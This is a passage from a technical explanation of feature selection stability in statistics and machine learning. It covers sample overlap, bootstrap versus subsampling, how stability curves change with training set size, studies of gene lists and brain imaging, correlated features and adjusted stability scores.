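Overlap between samples causes the most trouble in a stability curve, which plots a stability score against training set size. An analyst may compute the curve by drawing samples of increasing size, without replacement, from one large dataset. If the dataset has N rows, two samples of m rows share m/N of their rows on average. When m reaches N, the samples are identical, so any deterministic method scores 1, even if it has learned nothing more from the extra data.

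For a pool of 1,000 rows, the formulas above give:

| m | Shared rows | Variance, fresh samples | Variance, samples from the pool | Corrected score, two equal features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.0200σ² | 0.0180σ² | 0.06 |
| 500 | 50% | 0.0040σ² | 0.0020σ² | 0.33 |
| 900 | 90% | 0.0022σ² | 0.0002σ² | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.0020σ² | 0 | 1.00 |

Between m = 100 and m = 900, the variance falls by a factor of 9 between fresh samples and by a factor of 81 between samples from the pool. The values in the last column appear to improve steadily, although they should be 0 at every size because more data never helps to choose between two equally good features.

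Disjoint samples avoid this artefact. A pool of 1,000 rows provides ten disjoint samples of 100 rows but only two of 500, so stability can be measured only up to half the pool size. If the analyst can simulate the data, drawing a fresh sample for every fit removes that limit, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulation is.

A less thorough remedy is to keep m below a tenth of N, which limits the error to 0.06 in the example with two equal features. Another is to take one subset of each size and run ten-fold cross-validation within it. Any two training sets then share 8/9 of their rows at every size, so the scores are too high, but overlap does not make them rise. Drawing the samples with replacement helps only partly, since the score in the same example would still rise from 0.06 at m = 100 to 0.33 at m = 1,000.

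### Duplicate rows in bootstrap samples

Bootstrap samples can also make a method select too many features. Janitza, Binder and Boulesteix (2016), in *Pitfalls of hypothesis tests and model selection on bootstrap samples*, explain the cause with a test of whether a mean is zero. If the mean is zero, the test statistic has a variance of 1 in fresh data. In a bootstrap sample, the statistic varies around its value in the original dataset, which also varies around zero. The two variances add up to 2, so a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one 17% of the time.

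Janitza and colleagues measured how resampling affects the number of significant variables, using a US health survey of 1,914 people. They tested 28 variables for an association with C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, after shuffling the protein levels to remove any real association. Across 1,000 shuffles, an average of 1.36 variables were significant in the shuffled datasets, 6.12 in bootstrap samples of those datasets, and 1.40 in subsamples of 63.2% of the rows, drawn without replacement.

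Subsamples have a different drawback, which is that they detect fewer of the useful features. Suppose a method keeps every feature whose test statistic is beyond ±1.96, and a useful feature has an expected statistic of 3 in a dataset of n rows. Its chances of selection are:

| Training set | Useful feature | Useless feature |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample, n rows | 85% | 5% |
| Bootstrap sample | 77% | 17% |
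| Subsample, 0.632n rows | 66% | 5% |
| Random half-sample | 56% | 5% |

No resampling scheme reproduces both frequencies for a fresh sample. The same trade-off appears in the survey data. In the unshuffled data, 17 variables were significant, and the average was 18.4 in bootstrap samples and 14.7 in subsamples. Janitza and colleagues also fitted a boosting model, which builds its prediction in many small steps. It had 42 parameters on the full data, and an average of 44.3 in bootstrap samples and 34.7 in subsamples. The bootstrap models were closer to the original size in this case, but their extra parameters did not improve predictions.

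The inflation was larger in De Bin, Janitza and colleagues (2014), in *Subsampling versus bootstrapping in resampling-based model selection for multivariable regression*. They used backward elimination, which starts with all variables and repeatedly removes the least significant one. Their data came from 411 patients with brain tumours and from a study of lung function in 496 children, with 15 and 24 candidate variables. They compared the ordinary bootstrap with two smaller schemes that each draw 0.632n rows, one with replacement and one without. The average numbers of selected variables were:

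| Scheme | Brain tumour data | Lung function data |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, n draws | 6.9 | 8.9 |
| Bootstrap, 0.632n draws | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Subsample, 0.632n rows | 5.1 | 5.9 |

The two smaller schemes use training sets of the same size, so the difference between them comes from drawing with replacement. In the lung function data, 10,000 bootstrap samples produced 5,154 different models, while 10,000 subsamples produced only 927. Duplicates explain only part of this gap, because subsamples of 0.632n rows also overlap so much that a mean would show only 0.58 of the variation between fresh samples. The smaller number of models therefore does not prove that subsampling measures stability more realistically.

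A simulation gives better evidence because the relevant variables are known. De Bin and colleagues simulated 1,000 outcomes that depended on six of 25 variables. Selection frequencies from subsamples separated these six from the other 19 better than frequencies from either kind of bootstrap, mainly because bootstrap samples led to the selection of too many irrelevant variables.

The extra features selected in resamples can raise or lower a stability score, depending on whether it corrects for chance. They increase chance overlap, which raises uncorrected scores such as the Dice index, but useless features tend to differ from one resample to the next, which lowers the chance-corrected score. A simple check for inflated model size is to compare the average size across resamples with the size of the model fitted to all the data.

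Duplicates cause a separate problem when the analyst tunes the method on each resample. If cross-validation runs inside a bootstrap sample, copies of one row can be in both the training part and the test part. The model is then tested on rows it was trained on, which favours complex models. In an earlier version of their paper, Janitza, Binder and Boulesteix (2014) simulated 100 rows with 200 to 5,000 features and found that boosting ran for considerably more steps when they tuned it this way. Keeping all copies of a row in the same fold removed the excess. The same precaution makes sense for a lasso whose penalty is tuned by cross-validation.

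The bias is larger for some features than for others. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* found that forests built on bootstrap samples were biased toward variables with many categories, even when no variable was related to the outcome. With an unbiased type of tree, drawing rows without replacement removed this effect.

The choice between bootstrapping and subsampling does not matter for every method. *When Features Beat Noise* (2025) describes a selection method that fits a model to a new resample in each round, and found the two schemes "largely interchangeable" in their rates of false positives. In a lasso simulation, *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) found that bootstrap selection frequencies differed systematically from how often the lasso selected each feature in original samples. Subsampling left this bias largely unchanged, so switching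 to it does not always correct the bootstrap's bias. A method that always returns the top K features avoids inflated model sizes, but duplicate observations can still affect which features it returns.

### What a confidence interval leaves out

The confidence interval for the Nogueira score covers only resampling error, not the variation from one original dataset to another. This omitted variation can be large. For example, the test statistic of Janitza and colleagues has a variance of 2 in bootstrap samples, and half of that comes from the original dataset. Averaging the statistic over 100 bootstrap samples reduces the resampling part from 1 to 0.01 but leaves the dataset part at 1.

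The example with two equal features shows the consequence for a stability score. Three datasets from the same population could give these results with the bootstrap:

| Lucky lead of one feature | Resamples that select it | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 |
| One standard error | 84% | 0.47 |
| Two standard errors | 98% | 0.91 |

With 1,000 resamples, the 95% interval in the last row would run from about 0.88 to 0.95, although the score from fresh samples would be 0. More resamples would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. A lead as large as the one in that row occurs in about one dataset in 20, and a lead of at least one standard error occurs in about one in three.

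The same limit applies to published margins. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* reports a Jaccard index of 0.69 ± 0.085 for the elastic net. The margin is based on bootstrap resamples of one training set, so whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error, it cannot include the variation that patients from another hospital would add.

Disjoint halves do not solve this problem either, since their agreement is correct only on average over many datasets. If one of the two equal features leads by two standard errors in the full data, random halves agree on it 95% of the time. If the features are exactly tied in the full data, a lead in one half means a deficit in the other, so the halves almost never agree. Repeating the split does not remove this dependence on the dataset.

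With enough rows, an analyst can directly measure how much the stability score varies between datasets. For example, they can divide 5,000 rows into ten blocks of 500 and run the whole stability procedure separately in each block. The spread of the ten scores then includes both the variation between datasets and the resampling error. However, it applies to datasets of 500 rows, and the spread for 5,000 rows may be different.

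## How stability changes as the training set grows

More rows usually make feature selection more stable because they make the estimate of each feature's strength more precise, whether that strength is a correlation with the outcome, a weight or an importance score. The random error in these estimates typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rows, so halving the error takes four times as many rows. Features far from the selection cutoff settle first, while those close to it can keep moving in and out of the selected set long afterwards, and some never settle.

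### Two features competing for one place

Suppose a method selects whichever of two features has the higher estimated strength. The true strengths differ by a gap g, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The difference between the two estimates then has a standard deviation of √(2/n), and the method picks the stronger feature with probability

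p = Φ(g√(n/2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two fresh samples lead to the same choice with probability p² + (1 − p)².

| True gap | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 86% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 54% | 77% | 97.5% |
| 0.025 | 51% | 59% | 77% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Agreement depends only on g√n, where g is the gap and n is the number of training rows, so halving the gap means four times as many rows are needed for the same agreement. With a gap of 0.05, agreement is hardly better than chance at n = 100, rises steeply over the next few thousand rows and then levels off. With a gap of zero, agreement stays at 50% however large the training set is.

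*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) proves a similar result that does not require normal errors. If the variances of two independent estimates add up to at most ε times the squared gap, the estimates are in the right order with probability at least 1 − ε. In the example with a gap of 0.05, ε is 0.2 at n = 4,000, so the bound guarantees a probability of at least 80%, compared with 98.7% if the errors are normal.

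The bound for a whole selected set sums ε over every pair of one selected and one omitted feature. Picking 100 genes from 10,000 gives 990,000 such pairs, and some are likely to be nearly tied.

### The limit depends on the selection rule

The stability score of a method that always keeps the k strongest features tends to 1 as n grows, provided there is a clear gap in strength between the last feature it keeps and the first it omits. If the cutoff falls among equally strong features, the score levels off below 1. In the earlier example with five equally useful features, a method that keeps three of them would score 0.53 even with unlimited data.

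A significance test doesn't select a fixed number of features k, and the limit of its stability depends on its threshold. Suppose 10 of 100 independent features are related to the outcome, 90 are noise, and a method keeps every feature that is significant at the 5% level. With enough rows, the test always selects the ten real features, but it also selects each noise feature 5% of the time, however large n is. The mean model size is then 14.5, and the selection variances add up to 90 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.3. The Nogueira score levels off at 1 − 4.3/12.4, or about 0.66.

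A stricter threshold has a higher limit but takes longer to get there. This table compares the 5% test with a 0.05% test, assuming that each real feature has an expected test statistic of 0.1√n:

| n | Mean size, 5% test | Score, 5% test | Mean size, 0.05% test | Score, 0.05% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9.7 | 0.22 | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| 900 | 13.0 | 0.51 | 3.2 | 0.29 |
| 1,600 | 14.3 | 0.63 | 7.0 | 0.67 |
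| 2,500 | 14.5 | 0.65 | 9.4 | 0.92 |
| Unlimited | 14.5 | 0.66 | 10.0 | 0.995 |

In real data, few features have exactly no relation to the outcome. Suppose the 90 noise features instead have a tenth of the effect of the other ten. The 5% test eventually detects them too, and ends by selecting everything:

| n | Mean size | Mean overlap / mean size | Nogueira score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 16 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
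| 10,000 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 | 56 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 90,000 | 87 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| 160,000 | 98 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

Raw overlap approaches 1 because the test selects almost every feature. The corrected score falls towards 0 because the few features left out of each set are left out at random. Neither trend means that the test has become better or worse at selecting features, since every feature it adds has a real effect.

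The lasso has a related problem when the analyst tunes its penalty for prediction. It keeps selecting noise features even as n grows. When the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the lasso moves every estimated weight towards zero by the same amount and drops the features whose weights reach zero. A penalty large enough to remove all the noise features would also shrink the useful weights enough to harm the predictions.

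In the example with ten real features and 90 noise features, the expected prediction error is lowest when the lasso shrinks each weight by about 1.14 standard errors, provided the real effects are large. A noise feature's estimate exceeds that amount 25% of the time, so the lasso selects about 23 noise features. More rows reduce the standard error and the best penalty in the same proportion, so the lasso still selects about 23 noise features and its Nogueira score stays near 0.23. Predictions improve because the weights on the noise features become smaller.

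Even if stability approaches 1 as the training set grows, the selected features may still be wrong, because the lasso can consistently select a wrong feature when features are strongly correlated.

### A guarantee for rule lists

Bénard and colleagues proved that when SIRUS, their rule-list method, learns from two independent samples of n rows, the Dice index between the two lists tends to 1 as n grows. This happens because the share of the forest's trees that contain a given rule converges to a value that depends only on the population, so the same rules end up above SIRUS's selection threshold in both samples.

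The proof relies on four assumptions:

- Each tree learns from a subsample whose size grows without limit but becomes a vanishing fraction of n.
- The number of trees grows without limit.
- The features are continuous and have a positive probability density everywhere.
- The threshold is not exactly equal to any rule's limiting share.

The last assumption excludes a gap of zero between a rule's limiting share and the threshold, because such a rule could fall on either side of the threshold at any n. An exact tie is unlikely, since there are only finitely many possible rules, but a near-tie can delay convergence until n is very large, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence. The third assumption excludes yes-or-no features, such as sex in the Titanic data, although the software accepts them. An ordinary random forest would not satisfy the first assumption, because it trains each tree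 on a bootstrap sample of n rows.

The result also depends on SIRUS's restricted choice of cut points. Without that restriction, the Dice index would be 0 at every n, even if the cut points from the two samples moved closer together as n grew.

### Gene lists and the number of patients

Cancer researchers were among the first to ask how much training data stable feature selection needs. In *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006) developed a mathematical method for calculating how many patients each study needs for their gene lists to reach a chosen level of agreement. They estimated that each study would need several thousand patients for two lists of genes that predict breast cancer outcomes to typically overlap by 50%.

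A simplified calculation shows why the number is so large. Suppose the true correlations of 10,000 genes with survival follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.06. In a sample of size n, each measured correlation has a random error with standard deviation 1/√n, and the method keeps the 100 genes whose measured correlations are furthest from zero. Lists from two independent samples of the same size overlap by about 3% at n = 100, 21% at 600, 54% at 3,000 and 74% at 10,000.

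Many genes lie close to the cutoff, and more data only narrows the band in which they can change places. The band's width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so once the overlap is high, halving the remaining disagreement takes about four times as many patients. If the spread of the true correlations were 0.03 instead of 0.06, every sample size above would have to be four times as large to give the same overlap.

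Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, measured the overlap on real data by pooling eight breast cancer datasets produced with the same type of gene chip, with survival information for 1,372 patients. For each n from 100 to 600, Kim drew 200 random samples and listed the 100 genes most significantly related to survival in each. The average overlap rose roughly linearly, from 1.33% at n = 100 to 16.56% at n = 600. Kim considers this a good match for the prediction of Ein-Dor and colleagues, which Kim gives as 20% overlap with 500 to 800 patients and 50% with 2,000 to 3,000.

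However, the samples overlapped. Two samples of 600 from a pool of 1,372 share about 44% of their patients, compared with 7% for samples of 100, so part of the rise comes from drawing on a finite pool. Kim does not state the number of candidate genes, but if it was the roughly 22,000 probes on the chip, two random lists would share about 0.5% of their genes. With 44% of patients in common, two lists would share about 5% even if no gene were related to survival.

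When the spread of correlations in the simplified model above is set to reproduce Kim's 16.56% overlap, the features selected from disjoint samples overlap less than a third as much. Kim's figures therefore support the 2006 prediction less strongly than they seem to. The overlap may have grown more slowly than predicted because the pooled studies recorded different outcomes, some counting any relapse and others only distant metastases.

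Predictions became stable with far fewer training patients than the gene lists did. Kim set aside 100 patients, trained classifiers on random samples of the others and compared their predictions for the 100. With a simple linear classifier, two predictions for the same patient agreed 83.3% of the time with 100 training patients, 94.61% with 300 and 96.52% with 500. Many different gene lists can predict about equally well, which would explain much of why the predictions agreed more than the gene lists did.

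The contrast is not quite like-for-like, though. These training samples also shared patients, predictions agree by chance far more often than gene lists do, and the classifiers used every gene below a significance threshold instead of the top 100. Predictions that agreed were also not necessarily accurate. The lowest average error rate of any classifier Kim tried was 34.66%, at n = 500, compared with 50% for guessing.

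The benefit of more patients also seems to depend on the condition. *Quantifying stability in gene list ranking across microarray derived clinical biomarkers* (Schneckener, Arden and Schuppert, 2011) compared the top 5% of genes between pairs of eight breast cancer studies. The comparison covered several distinctions, such as whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors, whether it was of the highest grade and whether the cancer returned.

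Overlap rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of patients for receptor status and the highest grade, where the genetic differences lay mostly along the main directions of variation in the data. Sample size made little difference for relapse and age. Across all distinctions, sample size explained only 15% of the variation in overlap, while a measure of where the genetic differences lay explained 76%.

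More patients could still help to find genes related to relapse. The studies had only 95 to 286 patients each, about a threefold range. When effects are weak, a stability curve can be almost flat over such a range and rise later, as it does in the two-feature example with a gap of 0.025. The studies also differed in ways other than sample size, so comparing them does not isolate its effect.

### Feature weights in brain imaging

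Brain-imaging researchers have since measured agreement between disjoint halves of much larger datasets. They often predict a person's behaviour from functional connectivity, which is how closely the activity of two brain regions rises and falls together. In *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, Tian and Zalesky (2021) used 70,500 connections to predict test scores. They repeatedly drew 400 unrelated young adults, split them into halves of 200 and fitted the same model to each half.

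They compared the two sets of weights using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which in their analysis is equal to the Pearson correlation:

| Model | Fluid intelligence | Crystallised intelligence | Overall cognition | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Ridge regression | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

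Kernel ridge regression predicts a person's score from the scores of people with similar connectivity. Sex was much easier to predict than cognition, and the weights for predicting it were more reliable. Doubling each half to 400 people mostly gave modest gains, and the ICC for cognition stayed below 0.4 even under the most favourable settings. Repeated fits of the lasso and ridge regression to the same people had an ICC above 0.99, so random variation in fitting did not cause the low ICC.

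The same data also show that overlapping training sets can make weights look more reliable than they are. Within one half of the data, ridge weights from ten-fold cross-validation had an ICC above 0.98. Earlier studies that measured agreement across folds had reported fairly reliable weights.

Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, extended the comparison to 5,260 children, about 2,630 in each half. They predicted 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health, and kept children from the same study site in the same half. They also compared each model's original weights with Haufe-transformed weights, which measure how each feature varies with the model's predictions.

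Chen and colleagues give an example in which one connection equals the test score minus the effect of head motion, and a second contains only the motion. Adding the two connections predicts the score perfectly, so both get the same original weight. The transformed weight of the second connection is zero, because motion has no relation to the score. With 2,630 children per half, the average ICCs for the cognitive measures were:

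| Model | Original weights | Haufe-transformed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Ridge regression | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Lasso | 0.02 | 0.60 |

With kernel ridge regression, the reliability of the transformed weights reached 0.57 for personality and 0.53 for mental health, while that of the original weights was no higher than 0.09 for either. Reliability rose with sample size for both kinds of weight, but transformed weights from a sample of 200 were still more reliable than original weights from a sample of 2,630.

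Whether a few thousand people are enough therefore depends on what the researcher wants to explain. The lasso's transformed weights show fairly consistently which connections vary with its predictions. But its choice of connections is not repeatable, and an ICC of 0.02 for the original weights suggests that this choice was close to arbitrary. Across the 36 measures, those that the models predicted more accurately also had more reliable weights, as one would expect if stronger effects can be detected in smaller samples.

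An estimate of a single effect can become stable with far fewer people than a ranking of thousands of effects. *Neurofunctional underpinnings of individual differences in visual episodic memory performance* examined correlations between memory and activity in four brain areas. Researchers drew 5,000 random samples at each of 11 sizes from 26 to 1,000. The correlations varied widely in small samples, and even changed sign, but stabilised above 500 people. The four areas had already passed a significance test, so this analysis did not include the harder task of finding them.

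*Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile* searched data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, for combinations of brain and behaviour measures that correlate with each other. The correlations in held-out people were significantly higher than those from shuffled data only when the sample had at least 487 people. Detecting that a relation exists is again easier than identifying which features produce it.

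### Fewer rows or fewer features

A model can be inaccurate because it has too few rows or because it lacks important features. Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024), in *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, tested whether the two causes affect importance rankings differently. In separate experiments, they repeatedly cut the number of rows, usually by half, and removed features, starting with the most important. Each time, they trained random forests on 100 bootstrap samples and compared the average feature ranking with the ranking from the full dataset.

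They used three synthetic datasets, each with 10,000 rows and 20 independent features of steadily increasing importance. As they removed rows, the feature rankings changed slowly at first, then rapidly once the AUC fell below about 0.8. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. When they removed features instead, the order of the remaining features hardly changed, even at an AUC of 0.6 to 0.7.

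This fits the mechanism above. Removing a feature lowers accuracy but leaves n unchanged, so the importance of the remaining features can still be estimated precisely. Lee and colleagues also explain why rankings need many rows. With yes-or-no features, a row helps show which of two features matters more only if it contains exactly one of them and the other features leave the outcome undecided. Undecided rows become rarer as the two features get closer in importance. Ranking the two features requires at least two undecided rows, one with only the first feature and one with only the second. The chance of having both kinds is 12.5% among two undecided rows and 89% among ten.

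On six medical datasets, rankings were more stable under feature cutting in three and under row cutting in the other three. Only two of these differences were statistically significant, one in each direction. One reason for the mixed results is that features in real data are correlated, so removing one can change how much another contributes. When Lee and colleagues removed correlated features first, the results generally shifted in favour of feature cutting.

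The experiment compares each reduced dataset with the full dataset that contains it, so it does not give a stability curve in the usual sense. Two small samples with no rows in common would probably have agreed less with each other than either did with the full dataset.

### Datasets of different sizes

It is tempting to study the effect of n by comparing a small dataset with a large one, but the datasets usually differ in other ways too. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, audited seven datasets about education. For three of them, they measured how much feature importance varied across 100 random 80/20 splits:

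| Dataset | Students | Features | Outcome | Variance explained (linear model) | Variation in random forest importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher Ed | 145 | 31 | Course grade | 4% | 0.18–0.41 |
| UCI Student | 649 | 56 | Final school grade | 24% | 0.08–0.20 |
| OULAD | 32,593 | 44 | Pass or fail | 47% | below 0.12 |

The last column gives the standard deviation of each feature's importance divided by its mean. For OULAD, it covers the top ten features. Importance looks steadier in the larger datasets, but OULAD also includes assessment scores and online activity records, which are closely related to whether a student passes. Its features would probably have been easier to rank even if the datasets had been the same size. Ma and Zhang describe the analysis as exploratory.

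Their other results show how much stability can differ between datasets of similar size. For each dataset, they measured how much a linear model's prediction error varied across splits and divided this by the model's average improvement over always predicting the mean. The ratio was 0.12 for a dataset of 480 students, 0.36 for one of 649 and 0.12 for one of 666. It was 0.90 for the dataset of 145 students and 2.21 for one of 186 lecture segments, so the larger of these two was less stable.

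In their benchmark of selection methods, Schäfer and colleagues divide n by the number of features, counting only the rows in the smaller class for classification. Several simple filters, including the F-test and mutual information, were among the most stable methods at every level of this ratio. This result helps in choosing a method, but it cannot show how much the stability score for one dataset would change with more rows, because the ratio combines n with the number of features and the class balance.

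A controlled test of training set size keeps the features, outcome and population fixed. OULAD is large enough for 224 disjoint samples of 145 students or 50 samples of 649. A curve from these samples would show the effect of adding students from the same 22 course cohorts, not from new ones. This distinction can matter a great deal. In the UCI data, a linear model explained 24% of the variance in random splits but did worse than predicting the mean when Ma and Zhang tested it on a school left out of the training data.

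### Reading a stability curve

A stability score is meaningful only at a particular n, which is half the number of available rows when the score compares disjoint halves. The score also has to be compared with the highest one the selection rule can reach. A score of 0.65 is close to the maximum for the 5% test in the example above, but a method that keeps the ten strongest features and scores 0.65 could still improve with more rows.

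A steep stability curve usually means that the estimates are still settling and more rows would help. A flat curve is harder to interpret. If it is flat at a low level, there may be too few rows for the effects to stand out, the cutoff may fall among equally important features, or the selection rule may keep including noise features.

Selection frequencies help tell these cases apart. At its limit, the 5% test selects ten features every time and the other 90 about 5% of the time. A method that picks three of five equal features selects each of them 60% of the time. With too few rows, hardly any feature recurs often, and predictions on new data tend to be poor. A curve that is flat at small n may not stay flat as n grows.

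The stability curves of two methods can cross as n grows. In the comparison of significance tests, the 5% test scores 0.51 at n = 900 and the stricter test 0.29, but at n = 2,500 the stricter test scores higher, 0.92 to 0.65. An analyst with 1,800 rows who compared the tests on disjoint halves would choose the 5% test, although the stricter one is more stable at the full sample size. If the gap between two curves is closing near the largest n tested, their order at larger n is uncertain.

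Plotting the mean and range of model size beside the stability score shows whether the method still selects a similar number of features as n grows. Decision trees and significance tests can add features as n grows, which can raise uncorrected scores. In the example with 90 weak effects, the added features also lower the corrected score. Where the method allows it, the analyst can draw a second curve with k fixed at the same value for every n. Any change in that curve comes from how the method ranks the features, not from how many it keeps.

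## Correlated features that can replace one another

Most stability scores compare features by name, so when a method swaps one feature for a near-duplicate, they count the swap as disagreement even if the method's predictions hardly change.

### Two near-duplicate features

Suppose a method selects two of ten candidate features. On every resample it picks feature 2 and, at random, either feature 1 or feature 3, which are near-duplicates. Over many resamples, features 1 and 3 each have a selection frequency of 0.5 and a selection variance of 0.25. All other variances are zero, so the total variance is 0.5. The total expected by chance is 2 × (1 − 2/10) = 1.6, so the stability score of Nogueira and colleagues is 1 − 0.5/1.6 = 0.69. If the analyst merges features 1 and 3 before scoring, the method picks the same two of nine features every time, and the score is 1.

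The score can also reach 1 without any merging. If features 1 and 3 are exact copies, they tie on every resample, and software that breaks ties by column order always selects feature 1. The selected set never changes, but the choice between the two depends only on column order, and swapping their columns would reverse it. Shuffling the columns before each fit exposes such ties, because the score then falls back to 0.69.

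When a method designed to handle correlated features gets a high stability score, we can't tell from the score alone whether the data favoured the chosen features or the method merely had a consistent way of choosing among equivalent ones. *TangledFeatures* (2025) tests such a method on predicting a torsional angle, which describes how far a molecule is twisted around a bond. The method selected nearly the same features on every bootstrap sample, while a competing method often kept different redundant distances.

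Unlike exact copies, near-duplicates can be told apart with enough rows. Suppose the outcome depends on only one of two features, which has a correlation of 0.3 with it, and the two features have a correlation of ρ with each other. A method that picks the feature with the higher measured correlation is right with a probability of about Φ(0.3√(n(1 − ρ)/2)), with Φ defined as before. For a probability of 97.5%, it needs roughly this many rows:

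| Correlation between the features (ρ) | Rows needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85 |
| 0.9 | 850 |
| 0.974 | 3,300 |
| 0.994 | 14,000 |

The last two correlations come from two pairs of genes in a breast cancer dataset analysed by Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025) in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*. They argue that it is more reasonable to aim for one feature from each relevant group than for the exact true features, which may take far more data to find.

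### Many gene lists from one dataset

Real datasets can contain groups of features that predict about equally well. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, investigated why published lists of genes related to breast cancer survival had so little in common. A list of 456 genes and another of 231 shared only 17, and the 456-gene list shared only two with a third study's list. The studies used different patients, gene chips and types of analysis. To rule out these differences as the explanation, Ein-Dor and colleagues applied a single method to 96 patients from the study behind the 70-gene signature.

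They found three reasons for the instability:

- Many genes are related to survival. Of 5,852 genes, 1,234 had a significant correlation with it, with an expected false discovery rate of 10%.
- The differences between these correlations are small.
- The correlations vary considerably from one group of patients to another. With 77 patients, the random error was about 0.1, while the significant correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5.

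Pairs of lists of the top 70 genes, each list based on 77 of the 96 patients, shared 33.7 genes on average, even though any two sets of 77 patients had at least 58 in common. With bootstrap samples, the average overlap fell to 12.2 genes. Two random lists would share less than one gene on average.

Ein-Dor and colleagues then kept the training patients fixed and built classifiers from successive groups of 70 genes down the ranking. Seven other groups predicted outcomes as well as the top 70, including the genes ranked 701 to 770. When they repeated this on 1,000 random splits of the patients, more than 70% produced at least one such alternative. Each test set had only 19 patients, so a single error changed the error rate by about five percentage points, and some of the alternatives could have been moderately worse without a detectable difference.

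These groups of genes can replace each other for prediction even if their genes are not near-duplicates, so merging strongly correlated genes would remove only part of the instability.

### The Rashomon set

The Rashomon set is the set of models that perform almost as well as the best one. *VAR* (2025), which presents a tool for exploring such sets, traces the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman. To define the set, an analyst chooses a tolerance ε and includes every model whose loss on the data is within ε of the lowest.

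A Rashomon set comes from a single dataset without resampling, so it can give a very different impression from a stability score. In the twin example, breaking ties by column order gives a perfect stability score, but the Rashomon set still includes both the model with features 1 and 2 and the one with features 2 and 3.

Counting how often each feature appears in near-best sparse models helps identify replaceable features. In a simulation in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026), the outcome depended on features 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000. These were also the features that appeared most often in the near-best models, except that feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600. The two had similar importance scores, which suggests that they were close substitutes.

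The best model can also rank features very differently from a larger set of good models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranked features by how much the trees' fit worsened without each one, and compared rankings from the best tree, the best 100 trees and at least 10,000 trees. On one dataset, the ranking from the best tree had a Kendall correlation of −0.22 with the ranking from the largest set, compared with 0.64 for the best 100. Ties may explain part of the difference, because removing a feature that the best tree never tests does not change that tree, so all its unused features tie for last place.

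### Scores that give credit for similar features

Several stability scores count the selection of a similar feature as agreement. Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, compare existing scores of this kind with four new ones. For two selected sets, the new scores have the form

(r + a − E) / (√(k₁k₂) − E)

where r is the number of shared features, a is the credit for similar features, and k₁ and k₂ are the set sizes. E is the average value of r + a for random sets of the same sizes. The stability score is the average over all pairs of resamples.

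In SMA-Count, the version they recommend, the credit is the smaller of two counts: the number of features found only in the first set that have a similar feature among those found only in the second, and the same count with the sets swapped. In their experiments, two features are similar if their absolute correlation is at least 0.9.

E has no general formula because it depends on which features are similar. Bommert and Rahnenführer estimate it by drawing 10,000 random pairs of sets. In the twin example, we can calculate it exactly. Two random sets of two features share 0.4 features on average, and the chance of drawing one twin in each set adds 0.06, so E is 0.46. The sets {1, 2} and {2, 3} share one feature and get a credit of one, so they score 1. The sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} share no features but also get a credit of one, so they score (1 − 0.46) / (2 − 0.46) = 0.35. Without the credit,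 they would score −0.25.

Bommert and Rahnenführer compared stability scores on all 16,384 pairs of sets that can be formed from seven features, which fall into three groups of similar features. The four versions of their own score gave almost identical values. An older score with no correction for chance differed strongly from the rest. Another older score was often too high when several features in one set resembled the same feature in the other. They chose SMA-Count because it was the fastest of the four.

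SMA-Count can still overstate stability. Suppose one set contains two features from group A and one from group B, while the other contains one different feature from A and two different ones from B. Every feature has a counterpart in the other set, so the score is 1. One of the slower versions pairs each feature with at most one partner, which gives only two matches out of three.

A follow-up study, *Employing an Adjusted Stability Measure for Multi-Criteria Model Fitting on Data Sets* (2021), tested whether the adjustment helps in choosing models. On eight of 12 datasets, tuning for both accuracy and stability gave models with fewer features and similar or better accuracy than tuning for accuracy alone. On the five of those eight datasets that had many similar features, the benefit appeared only with the adjusted score.

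Sechidis and colleagues (2019), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations*, extend the Nogueira score instead. Their score is

1 − Σ c · cov / Σ c · cov₀

The sums run over all pairs of features, including each feature paired with itself. The analyst sets c, the similarity of the two features, and c is 1 when a feature is paired with itself. cov is the covariance of the two features' selections across resamples, and cov₀ is its value under random selection. If c is 0 for all pairs of different features, only the variances remain and the result is the Nogueira score.

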